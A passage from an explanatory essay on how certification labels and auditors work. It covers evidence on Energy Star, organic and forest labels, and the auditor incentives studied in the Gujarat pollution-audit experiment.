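Houde found 50 pairs of refrigerators from the same brand that were identical apart from electricity use and, in many cases, the label. The markup on certified models was 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points higher after allowing for the difference in electricity use.

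Houde puts the overall price premium for Energy Star products at 1% to 6%. This matches an estimate that the average buyer will pay $16 to $75 for the label, or 1.2% to 5.7% of the price of a refrigerator. Premiums for clothes washers and dishwashers were larger in national sales data, at around 8%.

Houde also concludes that the extra markup exceeds the value of the electricity saved, but this seems to rest on a mistake. The certified model in a pair saved about $100 of electricity over its lifetime, and these refrigerators cost $1,000 on average, so the saving was about 10% of the price, while Houde's comparison uses 1%. At 10%, the certified model is still a good buy unless it costs much more to make.

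### How buyers read a yes-or-no mark

American appliances must also carry EnergyGuide, a yellow label that shows how much energy the model uses in a year and roughly what that costs. Energy Star adds no information to this but is much quicker to read. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, used refrigerator sales at a large American retailer between 2008 and 2011 to estimate how many people use each label.

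Houde inferred customers' habits from their purchases rather than by asking them. If a refrigerator's sales drop when it loses its Energy Star label, although the refrigerator itself is unchanged, some customers must have been relying on the label. If customers buy more efficient models where electricity is expensive, some of them must be taking running costs into account. Customers who respond to neither the label nor electricity prices are ignoring energy use.

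| Household income | Consider running costs | Rely on Energy Star | Ignore both | What label users would pay beyond the energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The amounts in the last column are much higher than the roughly $100 that a refrigerator using 80 kWh less a year saves over its lifetime. Averaged over all buyers in each group, they come to between $34 and $73, which is why the average premium in shops is so modest. People who rely on the label may feel good about buying a green product, or may assume that a certified refrigerator is better made, but Houde's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

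The exact shares depend on Houde's assumption that every buyer belongs to one of three types, and real shoppers surely don't fit those types so neatly. Still, the model shows why the label's effect on energy use is ambiguous. The label helps people who would otherwise ignore energy use, but it can also lead others to stop looking any further. In the example above, someone who would have read the yellow label and bought the 340 kWh model may instead buy the 400 kWh model because it has the Energy Star label.

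Houde then simulated the same market without Energy Star, keeping products and prices unchanged. Buyers were slightly better off without the label, by about $5 to $12 each depending on income. Most of the label's estimated harm comes from treating the large sums in the table's last column as a mistake by buyers. If people enjoy owning a certified refrigerator, the label may not have made them worse off.

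### Energy saved compared with a market without the label

In its most recent annual report, EPA credits the programme's participants with conserving 520 billion kWh in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*. Any such figure depends on what manufacturers would have sold without the label.

Comparing products with the legal limit can overstate how much energy a label saves. Suppose 100 refrigerators are on sale, all with a legal limit of 500 kWh a year. With the label, 60 of them use 500 and 40 use 400, so the average is 460, which is 40 below the limit. Without the label, 70 might use 500 and the other 30 might use 360, because their makers would have to win over customers who compare running costs. The average would then be 458, so the label would have saved nothing.

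Houde (2018), in *The Incidence of Coarse Certification*, simulated the refrigerator market without Energy Star, letting manufacturers change their products and prices. More models just met the legal minimum, but a few exceeded the old Energy Star requirement by enough to raise the overall efficiency of the models on offer. Consumers were also better off. So the models bunched at the Energy Star threshold probably include some that would otherwise have been less efficient and some that would have been more efficient.

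That striking result isn't robust. Houde notes that the label could still benefit society if energy was cheap or the requirement very strict. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2013), an earlier version of the refrigerator research, found that the programme performed surprisingly well.

The published version instead simulates a licence fee that manufacturers would pay for each certified refrigerator. A $50 fee cut the market share of certified models by 7%. As in the simulation without the label, manufacturers offered more models at the legal minimum and more very efficient ones, but this time average electricity use rose by 13 kWh a year for each refrigerator sold. One possible explanation is that the label remains, so people who rely on it have no more reason than before to read the running costs. The evidence that Energy Star changed refrigerators is much stronger than the evidence that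 it saved electricity.

### The petrol-powered alarm clock

All of this assumes that labelled products meet the requirement. Until 2010, EPA and the Department of Energy (DOE), which helped run the programme, mostly took manufacturers' word for it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested the programme's checks by inventing four companies with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks (*Energy Star Program*, 2010).

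The companies then applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not responded on the other three when the investigation ended. One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock, 18 inches high. Officials told GAO that probably nobody had read its description, because the system flagged only unusual energy figures.

Another was an air cleaner, which the company's website pictured as a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. When the investigators claimed that their dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on the programme's list, officials asked them to confirm the figure by email and then approved it.

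Only four of the 20 products needed an independent check, including the two that the programme rejected, a ventilating fan and a light bulb. Officials contacted the fan's supposed tester, which had never seen it, and the bulb lacked the required laboratory certificate. The third, an air cleaner, needed proof that it met a safety standard, but officials accepted an email saying that it did. The programme never responded about the fourth, a string of lights.

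In practice, manufacturers declared for themselves that their products met Energy Star's numerical threshold. GAO's test showed that a dishonest firm could get the label for the cost of a website, but not that three-quarters of real labels were false. The investigators set out to deceive, whereas most manufacturers have a reputation to protect and competitors who test their products. EPA had checked 172 models by 2007 and found only three failures, according to its *Integrity Report 2007* (2007). GAO also did not examine the checks on products already in shops.

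### Third-party testing and what it found

EPA responded by requiring tests in laboratories it recognised, for products before they went on sale and for a sample of them afterwards, according to ACHR News' *Energy Star to Require Third-Party Testing*. The appliance makers' association AHAM says certified products have had to belong to an independent verification scheme since 1 January 2011. Houde describes the system as a hybrid in which some manufacturers could still simply submit a list of qualifying products.

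Depending on the product, certification bodies select 5% to 20% of the models in each category for later checks, according to ENERGY STAR's website. A model that fails loses the label. The brand owner pays for the test, and the certification body picks from products it certified itself, so the body has some reason not to check too closely.

In 2023, these bodies tested 1,218 models and EPA disqualified 74, which the programme reports as a 94% compliance rate (ENERGY STAR, 2024). The true share of compliant products could be higher or lower. ENERGY STAR says EPA nominates up to half of the models for testing, and if it picks the ones it suspects, the results will overstate how often products fail. Some of the 74 may also have failed their test in an earlier year and lost the label only in 2023.

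Compliance seems to have been much the same a decade earlier. The trade body for heating and cooling equipment put its own members' rate at 97.2% for 2012, four points above the programme's average, according to ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013), which implies an average of about 93%. A buyer can be fairly confident that a labelled product meets the requirement. This is easier to verify for a product label than for a management certificate, because a laboratory can buy the product and test it.

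### Raising the bar

Buyers learn less from the Energy Star label the longer its requirement stays unchanged. In the years after each revision, the share of refrigerators at the legal minimum fell and the share at the Energy Star threshold rose. Once most models qualify, buyers can no longer use the label to identify the most efficient ones. GAO noted that this had already happened in some categories, although the programme's governing law describes the label as being for products that meet the "highest energy conservation standards".

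EPA responds to this bunching by raising the requirement. When it did so in 2008, 1,278 of the 2,524 full-size refrigerator models on the American market lost the label, according to Houde. Shops still had enough certified refrigerators because new models were already arriving. Manufacturers rarely offered models that far exceeded the current requirement unless EPA had announced a higher one. So raising the requirement brought more efficient refrigerators to market, at least among products that bunched, though it's still unclear whether they would have arrived anyway.

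Some of the benefit went to sellers. After the 2008 revision, prices rose for both newly certified models and models that had never qualified. Houde suggests that a stricter threshold makes certified and uncertified refrigerators more different, so they compete less on price. The recession may also have played a part. Houde also raises the possibility, without testing it, that manufacturers hold back improvements so that EPA doesn't learn what they can achieve and set a stricter requirement next time.

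Frequent revisions also make the label harder for buyers to interpret, because a refrigerator that qualified last year may not qualify this year, and the label looks the same under both standards.

### The programme in 2026

The Trump administration considered eliminating Energy Star but decided to move it from EPA to DOE instead, according to Marshall's *EPA hands Energy Star to DOE* (2026). EPA and DOE's *2026 Memorandum of Agreement on the ENERGY STAR Program* (2026) made DOE the lead agency for ten years from 3 March. The agreement isn't binding, and either agency can leave with a year's notice. The agencies released a transition plan on 28 August, and the transfer should be complete by July 2027, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* (2026). DOE will also take over the trademark and the agreements with countries such as Canada and Japan, the trade association ASA reports in *ENERGY STAR Transition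 Plan Sets Twelve-Month Path from EPA to DOE* (2026).

Manufacturers have lobbied to keep the label. In the autumn, more than 30 business groups led by the National Association of Manufacturers asked Congress to give DOE at least $33 million for it, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國逾30商業團體籲國會 能源之星計畫應直接資助能源部* (2026). Congress had directed the same amount to the programme at EPA for the 2026 fiscal year (ASHRAE, 2026).

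The head of EPA had also talked about privatising Energy Star, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Popular Energy Star Program Moved to Energy Department* (2026). Houde's simulation suggests that a licence fee could cover the programme's costs. A fee of $10 per certified refrigerator would bring in about $65 million a year, more than the $57 million a year that the whole programme cost between 2008 and 2011. But consumers would pay nearly all of the fee, and Houde concludes that public funding is justified.

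The label has survived, but its requirements may not be keeping up. EPA has not been updating the specifications, according to the transition plan quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It has also dropped central air conditioners from the label, effective February 2026 (ENERGY STAR, 2025). DOE has proposed bringing back a rule from the first Trump administration on how it sets the legal minimums (Tamborrino, 2026, *DOE proposes updates to process rule for energy efficiency standards*). If the minimum for refrigerators stops rising, the Energy Star threshold will stop rising too unless DOE increases the percentage by which labeled models must beat the minimum.

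## Organic and sustainability labels: farm practice, food safety and forests

A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use, but it can't tell from a bag of coffee how the farmer fertilised the bushes, so an organic certificate depends on an inspector's visits and the farm's records. The certificate covers farming methods and sets no limit on bacteria in the food.

*Environmental and Economic Impacts of Growing Certified Organic Coffee in Colombia* (Ibanez and Blackman, 2015) lists the requirements for organic certification. Growers must replace chemical fertiliser with composted organic matter, and synthetic insecticides and herbicides with natural methods of controlling pests and weeds. They must also conserve the soil (for example, by planting shade trees), use little fossil fuel, and pollute as little as possible when processing the harvest. Before certification, they go through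 a transition of two to three years without chemical inputs. After that, an inspector visits at least once a year.

The rules are somewhat looser in practice. Inspectors can authorise occasional chemical use, and they enforce the bans more strictly than the required practices, such as soil conservation.

Switching to organic is expensive for a farm that depends on chemicals, because its harvest shrinks before it can charge the organic price, but a farm that never used them gives up nothing. By Spence's condition, this difference in cost should make the seal good at identifying farmers who work without chemicals, though many of them may have farmed that way before they were certified.

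### Coffee farms in Costa Rica and Colombia

Blackman and Naranjo (2012), in *Does eco-certification have environmental benefits?*, used data on more than 2,600 coffee farms in central Costa Rica to compare organic farms with matched uncertified ones. Certification significantly reduced the use of all three chemicals they studied, which were pesticides against soil worms, herbicides and chemical fertiliser. It also clearly increased the use of organic fertiliser, but not of the other three good practices they examined, which were shade trees, windbreaks and measures against soil erosion.

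Blackman and Naranjo attribute part of the result to the region. Coffee growers there rely heavily on chemicals, so few already met the organic standard, and most applicants had to change their practices to comply with the ban on chemicals. Such a ban can have little effect where few growers use the chemical. In the part of Colombia that Ibanez and Blackman studied, only 4% of growers used herbicides in 1997, and certification had no detectable effect on herbicide use.

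But only about 1% of the Costa Rican growers were certified, or a few dozen farms. Even if 95% of growers in a region depend on chemicals, every certified farm could come from the other 5%. The data also came from a single date, so Blackman and Naranjo could not check how the certified growers had farmed before certification, and matching alone can't rule out sorting.

Ibanez and Blackman could look back. In 2008 they surveyed growers in Cauca, in the south of Colombia, about their practices in 2007 and in 1997, before nearly all of the organic growers had certified. Their analysis compared 52 growers who certified between those years with 158 who never did. The last column shows their difference-in-differences estimate, which also uses matching:

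| Share of growers who | Certified, 1997 → 2007 | Never certified, 1997 → 2007 | Estimated effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chemical fertiliser | 23% → 10% | 53% → 46% | −13 (not significant) |
| Use insecticide | 13% → 2% | 23% → 16% | −10 (not significant) |
| Dump sewage in fields | 52% → 15% | 46% → 32% | −26 |
| Use organic fertiliser | 38% → 87% | 22% → 42% | +34 |
| Fertilise with coffee pulp | 46% → 96% | 55% → 80% | +26 |

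The gap in chemical fertiliser use (first row) mostly reflects which growers sought certification. Certified growers were 36 percentage points less likely to use it in 2007, but the gap was already 30 points in 1997, before they were certified. By contrast, the future organic growers were slightly more likely than the others to dump sewage in 1997, but only about half as likely ten years later. Certification also increased the use of coffee pulp as fertiliser, which inspectors don't check. It had no effect on shade trees, which more than 90% of both groups already had.

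When Ibanez and Blackman used matching alone on the 2007 figures, certification appeared to cut chemical fertiliser use by 25 to 38 points. They had matched growers on farm size, coffee variety, municipality and other traits, but not on whether they used chemical fertiliser in 1997, so much of the earlier gap remained. They calculated that an unmeasured trait would have to more than triple a grower's odds of certifying to overturn this estimate, but in the raw figures, growers who used no chemical fertiliser in 1997 had nearly four times the odds of certifying later.

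The before-and-after comparison relied on growers' memories of what they did 11 years earlier, and certified growers had a reason not to admit to using banned chemicals. It also left out five growers who had dropped their certification, so the results apply only to those who kept it.

Ibanez and Blackman conclude that strict, well-defined rules that independent inspectors enforce on each farm matter more than how growers farmed beforehand. This is plausible, and Blackman and Naranjo draw much the same lesson from Costa Rica. But both studies examined strict schemes, so neither shows what a lax scheme would have done in the same villages.

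### What farmers earned

Certified growers in Cauca harvested 42% less coffee per hectare than uncertified ones, before matching. They received about a fifth more for each unit they sold and spent about a third as much on inputs such as fertiliser. After matching, their net revenue per hectare was lower in every version of the calculation, but the difference was never statistically significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable gain or loss. There were no income figures for 1997, so the researchers could not compare changes in income between the two groups.

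Few farms that depend on chemicals have a reason to convert if organic growers earn no more than their neighbours. Blackman writes in Resources that the premium for organic coffee is usually 10% to 20%, and that paperwork for certification and monitoring can easily cost 5% of sales.

Results for other farm labels are similar. In *Effectiveness of agricultural certification schemes for improving socio-economic outcomes*, Oya, Schaefer and colleagues (2017) reviewed 43 impact evaluations from low- and middle-income countries. Certified farmers received higher prices and earned more from their certified crop, but their total household income was generally no higher. Certified employers paid hired workers slightly lower wages. Children of certified producers attended school more.

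One reason the gains fade is that farmers can't always sell their whole crop as certified. Traldi (2021), in *Progress and pitfalls*, cites a 2014 report that found 40% of the world's coffee met some sustainability standard, but buyers bought only 10% as certified. A farmer may therefore pay to certify the whole field and earn the premium on only a quarter of the harvest.

### What the later reviews found

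By 2011, Blackman and a colleague had found only 11 credible studies of sustainability labels. Ten years later, Traldi's review of farm standards alone found 45 studies with a comparison group. On average across the cases in those studies, 51% of results favoured certified farms, 41% showed no difference and 8% favoured uncertified farms. For environmental results alone, the shares were 47%, 47% and 6%.

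These percentages count results without weighing their size, and "no difference" often means only that the sample was too small to detect a difference. About 75% of the cases concerned coffee, which is unusual among crops because it grows well under trees. Organic farmland made up about 72% of the certified area that Traldi tallied but only 21% of the cases, and none of the studies came from North America.

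Most of the environmental results also describe what farmers did, such as how much fertiliser they used. Only about 40% describe the condition of the forest, soil or wildlife, and none came from measuring water directly. Farmer surveys supplied 58% of the environmental results. There is fairly good evidence that organic rules change farming practices, at least in coffee, but much less evidence on whether streams and soils improve as a result.

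### Residues, bacteria and health

*Are Organic Foods Safer or Healthier Than Conventional Alternatives?* (Smith-Spangler, Brandeau and colleagues, 2012) combined 223 studies of the contents of food with 17 studies of people. Organic produce was 30 percentage points less likely than conventional produce to have any detectable pesticide residue (95% confidence interval 23 to 37).

The publisher, the American College of Physicians, described this as a 30% reduction in exposure in its press release, *No Nutritional or Safety Differences Between Organic and Conventional Foods* (2012). But the figure counts samples with any residue, so it doesn't show how much pesticide people ate. Organic produce isn't free of pesticides either, since the rules allow some that come from natural substances.

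Fewer residues do not necessarily make food safer. Few organic or conventional samples exceeded the legal limits, and the difference between the two was small. *Organic Food Conclusions Don't Tell the Whole Story* (Holzman, 2012) reports critics' objection that the review left out relevant research on the harm pesticides do. The review's combined estimates used only nine residue studies, and only three of those covered residues above the limits. The limits may also be too loose. *Human health implications of organic food and organic agriculture*, a 2017 review, notes that some studies link certain pesticides to poorer cognitive development in children at current levels of exposure, and that regulators had not used these findings in their formal risk assessments.

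The findings on bacteria are different, because organic rules are not mainly about hygiene. Smith-Spangler and colleagues found no difference in how often organic and conventional produce carried *E. coli*, a gut bacterium that includes some dangerous strains. Bacteria were common on both organic and conventional chicken and pork. In 2011, sprouts from an organic farm in northern Germany caused an *E. coli* outbreak that killed more than 50 people. Investigators traced the outbreak to imported seeds, not the farm's organic status, but that status didn't protect customers.

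Organic rules do restrict antibiotics, and bacteria resistant to three or more antibiotics were 33 percentage points less common in organic chicken and pork than in conventional (95% confidence interval 21 to 45). Later evidence is more mixed. *Microbial Food Safety Assessment of Organic Food and Feed* cites an American study that also found fewer resistant bacteria in organic meat, and others that found no difference in Korean chicken, Brazilian cheese or lettuce.

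| What a shopper may care about | Do organic rules target it? | Organic compared with conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Any detectable pesticide residue | Yes, for synthetic pesticides | 30 points less common |
| Residues above the legal limit | Only indirectly | Small difference |
| *E. coli* on produce | Not mainly | No difference |
| Any bacteria on chicken and pork | No | No difference |
| Bacteria resistant to three or more antibiotics | Yes, by restricting antibiotics | 33 points less common, though later results vary |

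The label seems to have changed what its rules target but not related attributes. A shopper worried about bacteria would learn more from a separate certificate based on a hygiene audit of the packing plant.

Evidence on organic food's health effects is weak. *The Level of Adherence to Organic Food Consumption and Risk of Cancer* (Theodoridis, Papaemmanouil and colleagues, 2025) combined three cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. Those who ate the most organic food developed cancer at 0.93 times the rate of those who ate the least, with a 95% interval of 0.78 to 1.12, so the difference could easily be chance. For breast and bowel cancer, the ratio was 1.01. The researchers rated the certainty of all these estimates as very low, partly because results differed between cohorts and people reported their own diets.

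Some studies do link organic food to better health. In a French cohort of 62,224 people, those who ate the most organic food had a 37% lower risk of obesity over about three years, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Organic Food*. The comparison adjusted for income, energy intake and other factors. But people who buy organic food also tend to eat more plants, drink less alcohol and exercise more, so the lower risk may again reflect sorting, this time among customers instead of firms. Randomly assigning people to organic or conventional diets would avoid this problem, but *A Systematic Review of Organic Versus Conventional Food Consumption* (Vigar, Myers and colleagues, 2019) found few clinical trials that measured health directly among the 35 papers it covered.

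### What shoppers read into the seal

Many shoppers believe organic food is better in general. Smith-Spangler and colleagues described a "widespread perception" that it is more nutritious, but found no strong evidence that it is. Americans spent more than $26 billion on organic food in 2010, up from $3.6 billion in 1997, and some of it cost twice as much as the conventional equivalent.

In *The "organic" path to obesity?* (Schuldt and Schwarz, 2010), students judged cookies made with organic flour and sugar to have fewer calories than ordinary cookies, although how wheat is grown doesn't affect its calories.

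The seal is accurate in such cases because the farmer followed the rules, but the shopper drew a conclusion that the rules don't support. Edelman's argument about TRUSTe, that people take a seal as a general sign of good conduct, applies here. A stricter audit wouldn't help, since it would only establish more firmly that the farmer had avoided synthetic chemicals. Sellers have little reason to correct the mistake, because some of the premium may depend on it.

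### Forests and palm oil

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), whose members include environmental groups and timber companies, sets rules for how owners manage and log their forests. Outside auditors certify forests that follow the rules, but certification can protect only the trees still standing when the owner applies.

In *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?*, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2018) used matching and difference-in-differences to compare certified and uncertified forests in Mexico, and found no detectable effect of FSC certification on deforestation. This may be partly because communities that live by selling timber already have a reason not to clear their forests. Deforestation is also a crude measure of a scheme that permits logging, because satellite records of cleared land can miss more careful felling or better protection of streams.

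In *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia*, Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak (2015) used a similar design to study Indonesian Borneo. They found that between 2000 and 2008, FSC certification reduced deforestation by five percentage points compared with uncertified logging areas, but increased the area of small gaps inside the forest by an average of four square kilometres. Clearing for plantations was a serious threat in Borneo, which may be why certification had more deforestation to prevent there.

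Palm oil is the clearest example of how little a working label can achieve when it is applied to the wrong land. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), a body of growers, buyers and campaign groups, launched in 2004, and by 2017 its certificates covered about 12% of the world's palm-oil area, according to Traldi's figures. The RSPO's early rules barred growers from replacing primary forest with new plantings after November 2005, so a company that had cleared its land before then could meet that requirement without changing anything.

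*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) compared certified plantations with matched uncertified ones, using satellite records of tree loss from 2001 to 2015. Certified plantations lost 6.6% of their remaining forest each year, about a third less than the estimated 9.8% they would have lost without certification. Certification had no detectable effect on fires or on forest loss on peat, the swampy soil that releases large amounts of carbon when growers drain it.

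Cutting the annual deforestation rate from 9.8% to 6.6% is a substantial improvement, but most of the plantations had little forest left when they certified. The cut saves 320 hectares in the first year on a plantation with 10,000 hectares of forest, but about three hectares on a plantation with 100. By 2015, certified plantations held less than 1% of the forest remaining inside Indonesia's palm-oil plantations. Growers with forest to clear had the most to lose by joining, and this sorting limited how much forest the label could save as well as exaggerating its benefit.

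The RSPO tightened its rules on clearing forest in November 2018, after the period that Carlson and colleagues studied. Whether the stricter rules save more forest depends partly on whether growers who still have forest join the RSPO.

Studies of individual plantations can also miss clearing that moves elsewhere, as *Voluntary sustainability standards can mitigate deforestation-export trade-offs* points out. If a certified estate spares a forest and an uncertified neighbour clears another to meet the same demand, a matched comparison still shows a benefit, and a larger one if the neighbour is in the comparison group. Labels can also benefit forest beyond the certified land. A study of Ethiopian coffee in Traldi's review found that the Rainforest Alliance label, which sets rules for farming among trees, improved forest quality both on certified land and around it.

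### Organic grain that wasn't organic

All of these comparisons assume that certified farmers do roughly what they say. Randy Constant, a farmer from Missouri, sold more than $142 million of grain as organic between 2010 and 2017, and most of it was not. Much of it went to livestock farmers, whose meat and eggs were then sold as organic although the animals had eaten conventional feed. Those farmers may have followed every rule and still sold a falsely labelled product. In 2019 a federal judge sentenced Constant to more than ten years in prison.

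Organic corn looks the same as ordinary corn but sells for much more, so a seller can profit by changing the paperwork. Laboratory tests for pesticide residues or modified genes can catch some cheating, but a clean sample doesn't prove that the farmer followed the rules. Constant's fraud continued for seven years despite annual inspections.

The US Department of Agriculture issued its Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule in January 2023, partly in response to fraud of this kind and to doubts about imported grain. Businesses had to comply from March 2024. Many brokers and traders who had handled organic goods without a certificate now need one, and every organic import needs an electronic certificate. Certifiers must make unannounced inspections of at least 5% of the businesses they certify each year.

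Inspectors must also check that the quantities add up. A farm with 1,000 certified acres and a good harvest of 150 bushels an acre grows 150,000 bushels of organic corn, so it can't honestly sell 400,000 from one year's crop. An inspector can detect the excess from sales records and a map, without testing any grain, if the records are genuine and the farm doesn't split its sales among buyers whose records nobody compares.

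## Auditors: who pays them and whether they report the truth

An organic inspector who compares a farm's acreage with its sales can catch a fraud like Randy Constant's, if the inspector wants to find it. But a firm usually chooses and pays its certification body, and can switch to another. A body that finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. This is a conflict of interest even if most auditors are honest, because the lenient ones will tend to win more work.

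An auditor can be lenient without lying, by classifying a serious nonconformity as a minor one, which the firm can settle with a plan, or by spending less time on the factory floor and more with the files.

Certification bodies rarely seem to fail their existing clients. In 2000, American firms held 35,018 ISO 9000 certificates and lost only 17 of them for failing a recertification audit, according to Quality Magazine's *Registrars and ISO 9000 Credibility* (2003). The 17 is probably an undercount, because another 6.4% of certificates ended for other or unknown reasons. Most firms also know what the auditor will look for and prepare for it. Still, a firm that only wants the certificate has good reason to prefer an easy auditor.

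### Shopping around

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes when a firm would choose a lenient certifier. In the model, the firm knows that some certifiers care more about firms' interests and others more about buyers'. The certifier it picks studies the product, may demand changes, and either endorses the product or refuses. Buyers then decide whether to buy. A tough certifier is less likely to endorse the product, but its endorsement persuades more buyers or lets the firm charge more.

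Suppose neither buyers nor the firm knows a product's quality, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. Buyers will buy only if they expect an average quality of at least 6.

| Certifier's pass mark | Chance that the product passes | Average quality of products that pass | Do buyers buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5.5 | No |
| 2 | 80% | 6.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 50% | 7.5 | Yes |

The firm does best with the pass mark of 2, because that certifier is the most lenient one whose certification buyers still accept. This may hold even if buyers pay more for tougher certification. If they pay in proportion to expected quality, the firm can expect 4.8 (0.8 × 6) with a pass mark of 2, but only 3.75 (0.5 × 7.5) with a pass mark of 5.

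If the product had other attractions, so that buyers would accept an average quality of 5.5, the firm would choose the pass mark of 1. Lerner and Tirole conclude more generally that more attractive offerings go to friendlier certifiers, so a friendly certifier can be a sign of a strong product. In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, Chiao, Lerner and Tirole found that the friendlier organisations endorsing technical standards tended to have the better standards.

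Buyers in this example know how tough each certifier is, so nobody is deceived. With ISO 9001, many buyers see only that a supplier has a certificate. If they can't tell a pass mark of 1 from one of 5, a firm gains nothing by choosing the tougher certifier and may as well choose the easiest. Lerner and Tirole find that regulation often can't improve on firms' own choices and sometimes makes things worse, but that argument is weaker where buyers can't judge the certifier.

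### The Gujarat experiment

It is usually hard to tell whether auditors report the truth, because nobody else measures the same thing at the same time. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues arranged for someone else to take the same measurements alongside the auditors in Gujarat, India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plant hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to conduct audits.

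Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples cost about 40,000. So some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which ran for two years and differed from the old one in four ways:

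- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

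Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of plants under that system exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the re-checks found only 19% in that range. The reports resemble the bunching of refrigerators at the Energy Star threshold, except that here the auditors had changed the numbers without any change in the plants' emissions.

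Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just under the particulate limit, when 14% actually were.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't be due to better auditors joining the new system. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the four changes, although reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy.

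The plants then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because plants slightly over a limit had little to fear from an honest report. Gujarat's regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it ordered or threatened this in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold.

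The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction, because part of it comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. In a summary for policymakers, they put the reduction at 28% and report that Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

### From compulsory audits to voluntary labels

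These audits were legally required, unlike voluntary labels, but the result should still carry over in part because the arrangement that corrupted the audits is the same. Duflo and colleagues name ISO 14001 as another scheme in which the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. If auditors will misreport a number that a laboratory can check, the same incentives probably also distort their judgements about procedures.

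The reforms may be harder to copy. An engineering college can check an auditor's chimney reading by measuring again ten days later, but two competent, honest auditors may disagree about whether a firm reviews its safety procedures properly, which makes it difficult to pay auditors for accuracy. A firm with a voluntary label can also leave the scheme if it dislikes its auditor. Strict auditing might then sort firms better, as Spence's condition implies, while reducing the number that improve.

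The cleaner plants were also responding to a regulator that had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of them in the year before the experiment. A firm that fails a voluntary audit loses only the certificate, so honest auditing might change its behaviour much less unless its customers insist on the certificate.

Under the old system, the regulator distrusted the audit reports so much that it barely reviewed them, and an honest auditor gained little. Voluntary labels may have an advantage here, because customers who rely on a certificate have more reason to care who issued it.

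### Auditors in supplier factories

Large brands often require their supplier factories to follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours, wages and safety, and send auditors to check. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

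The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another, so lasting differences between factories could not distort the results. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it is unlikely to have sent particular auditors to the worst factories. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

| Audit | Difference in violations found |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 0.6 fewer |
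| An auditor had visited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | Nearly 0.5 more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more course | 0.14 more |

Experienced auditors found more violations, though each extra year of experience added less. Graduate degrees made no detectable difference. Auditors found slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but that difference could be due to chance.

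Who pays has an effect of 8%, which is small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid often couldn't go elsewhere for a more favorable report, so the power to choose the auditor may matter more than the payment. The study can't show how many violations both kinds of audit missed, because nobody re-checked the factories, or how much milder the auditor's competitors were, because every audit came from one company.

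The other differences in the table suggest that dishonesty isn't the only problem. An auditor who has been to a factory before may look at the same things again or have become friendly with the managers. The researchers suggest that workers in these factories, who are mostly women, speak more openly to female auditors. Brands could ask for different auditors each time and for well-trained, mixed-gender teams, but few did.

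Even a recent certificate can be badly wrong. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids.

### ISO 9001 auditing in China

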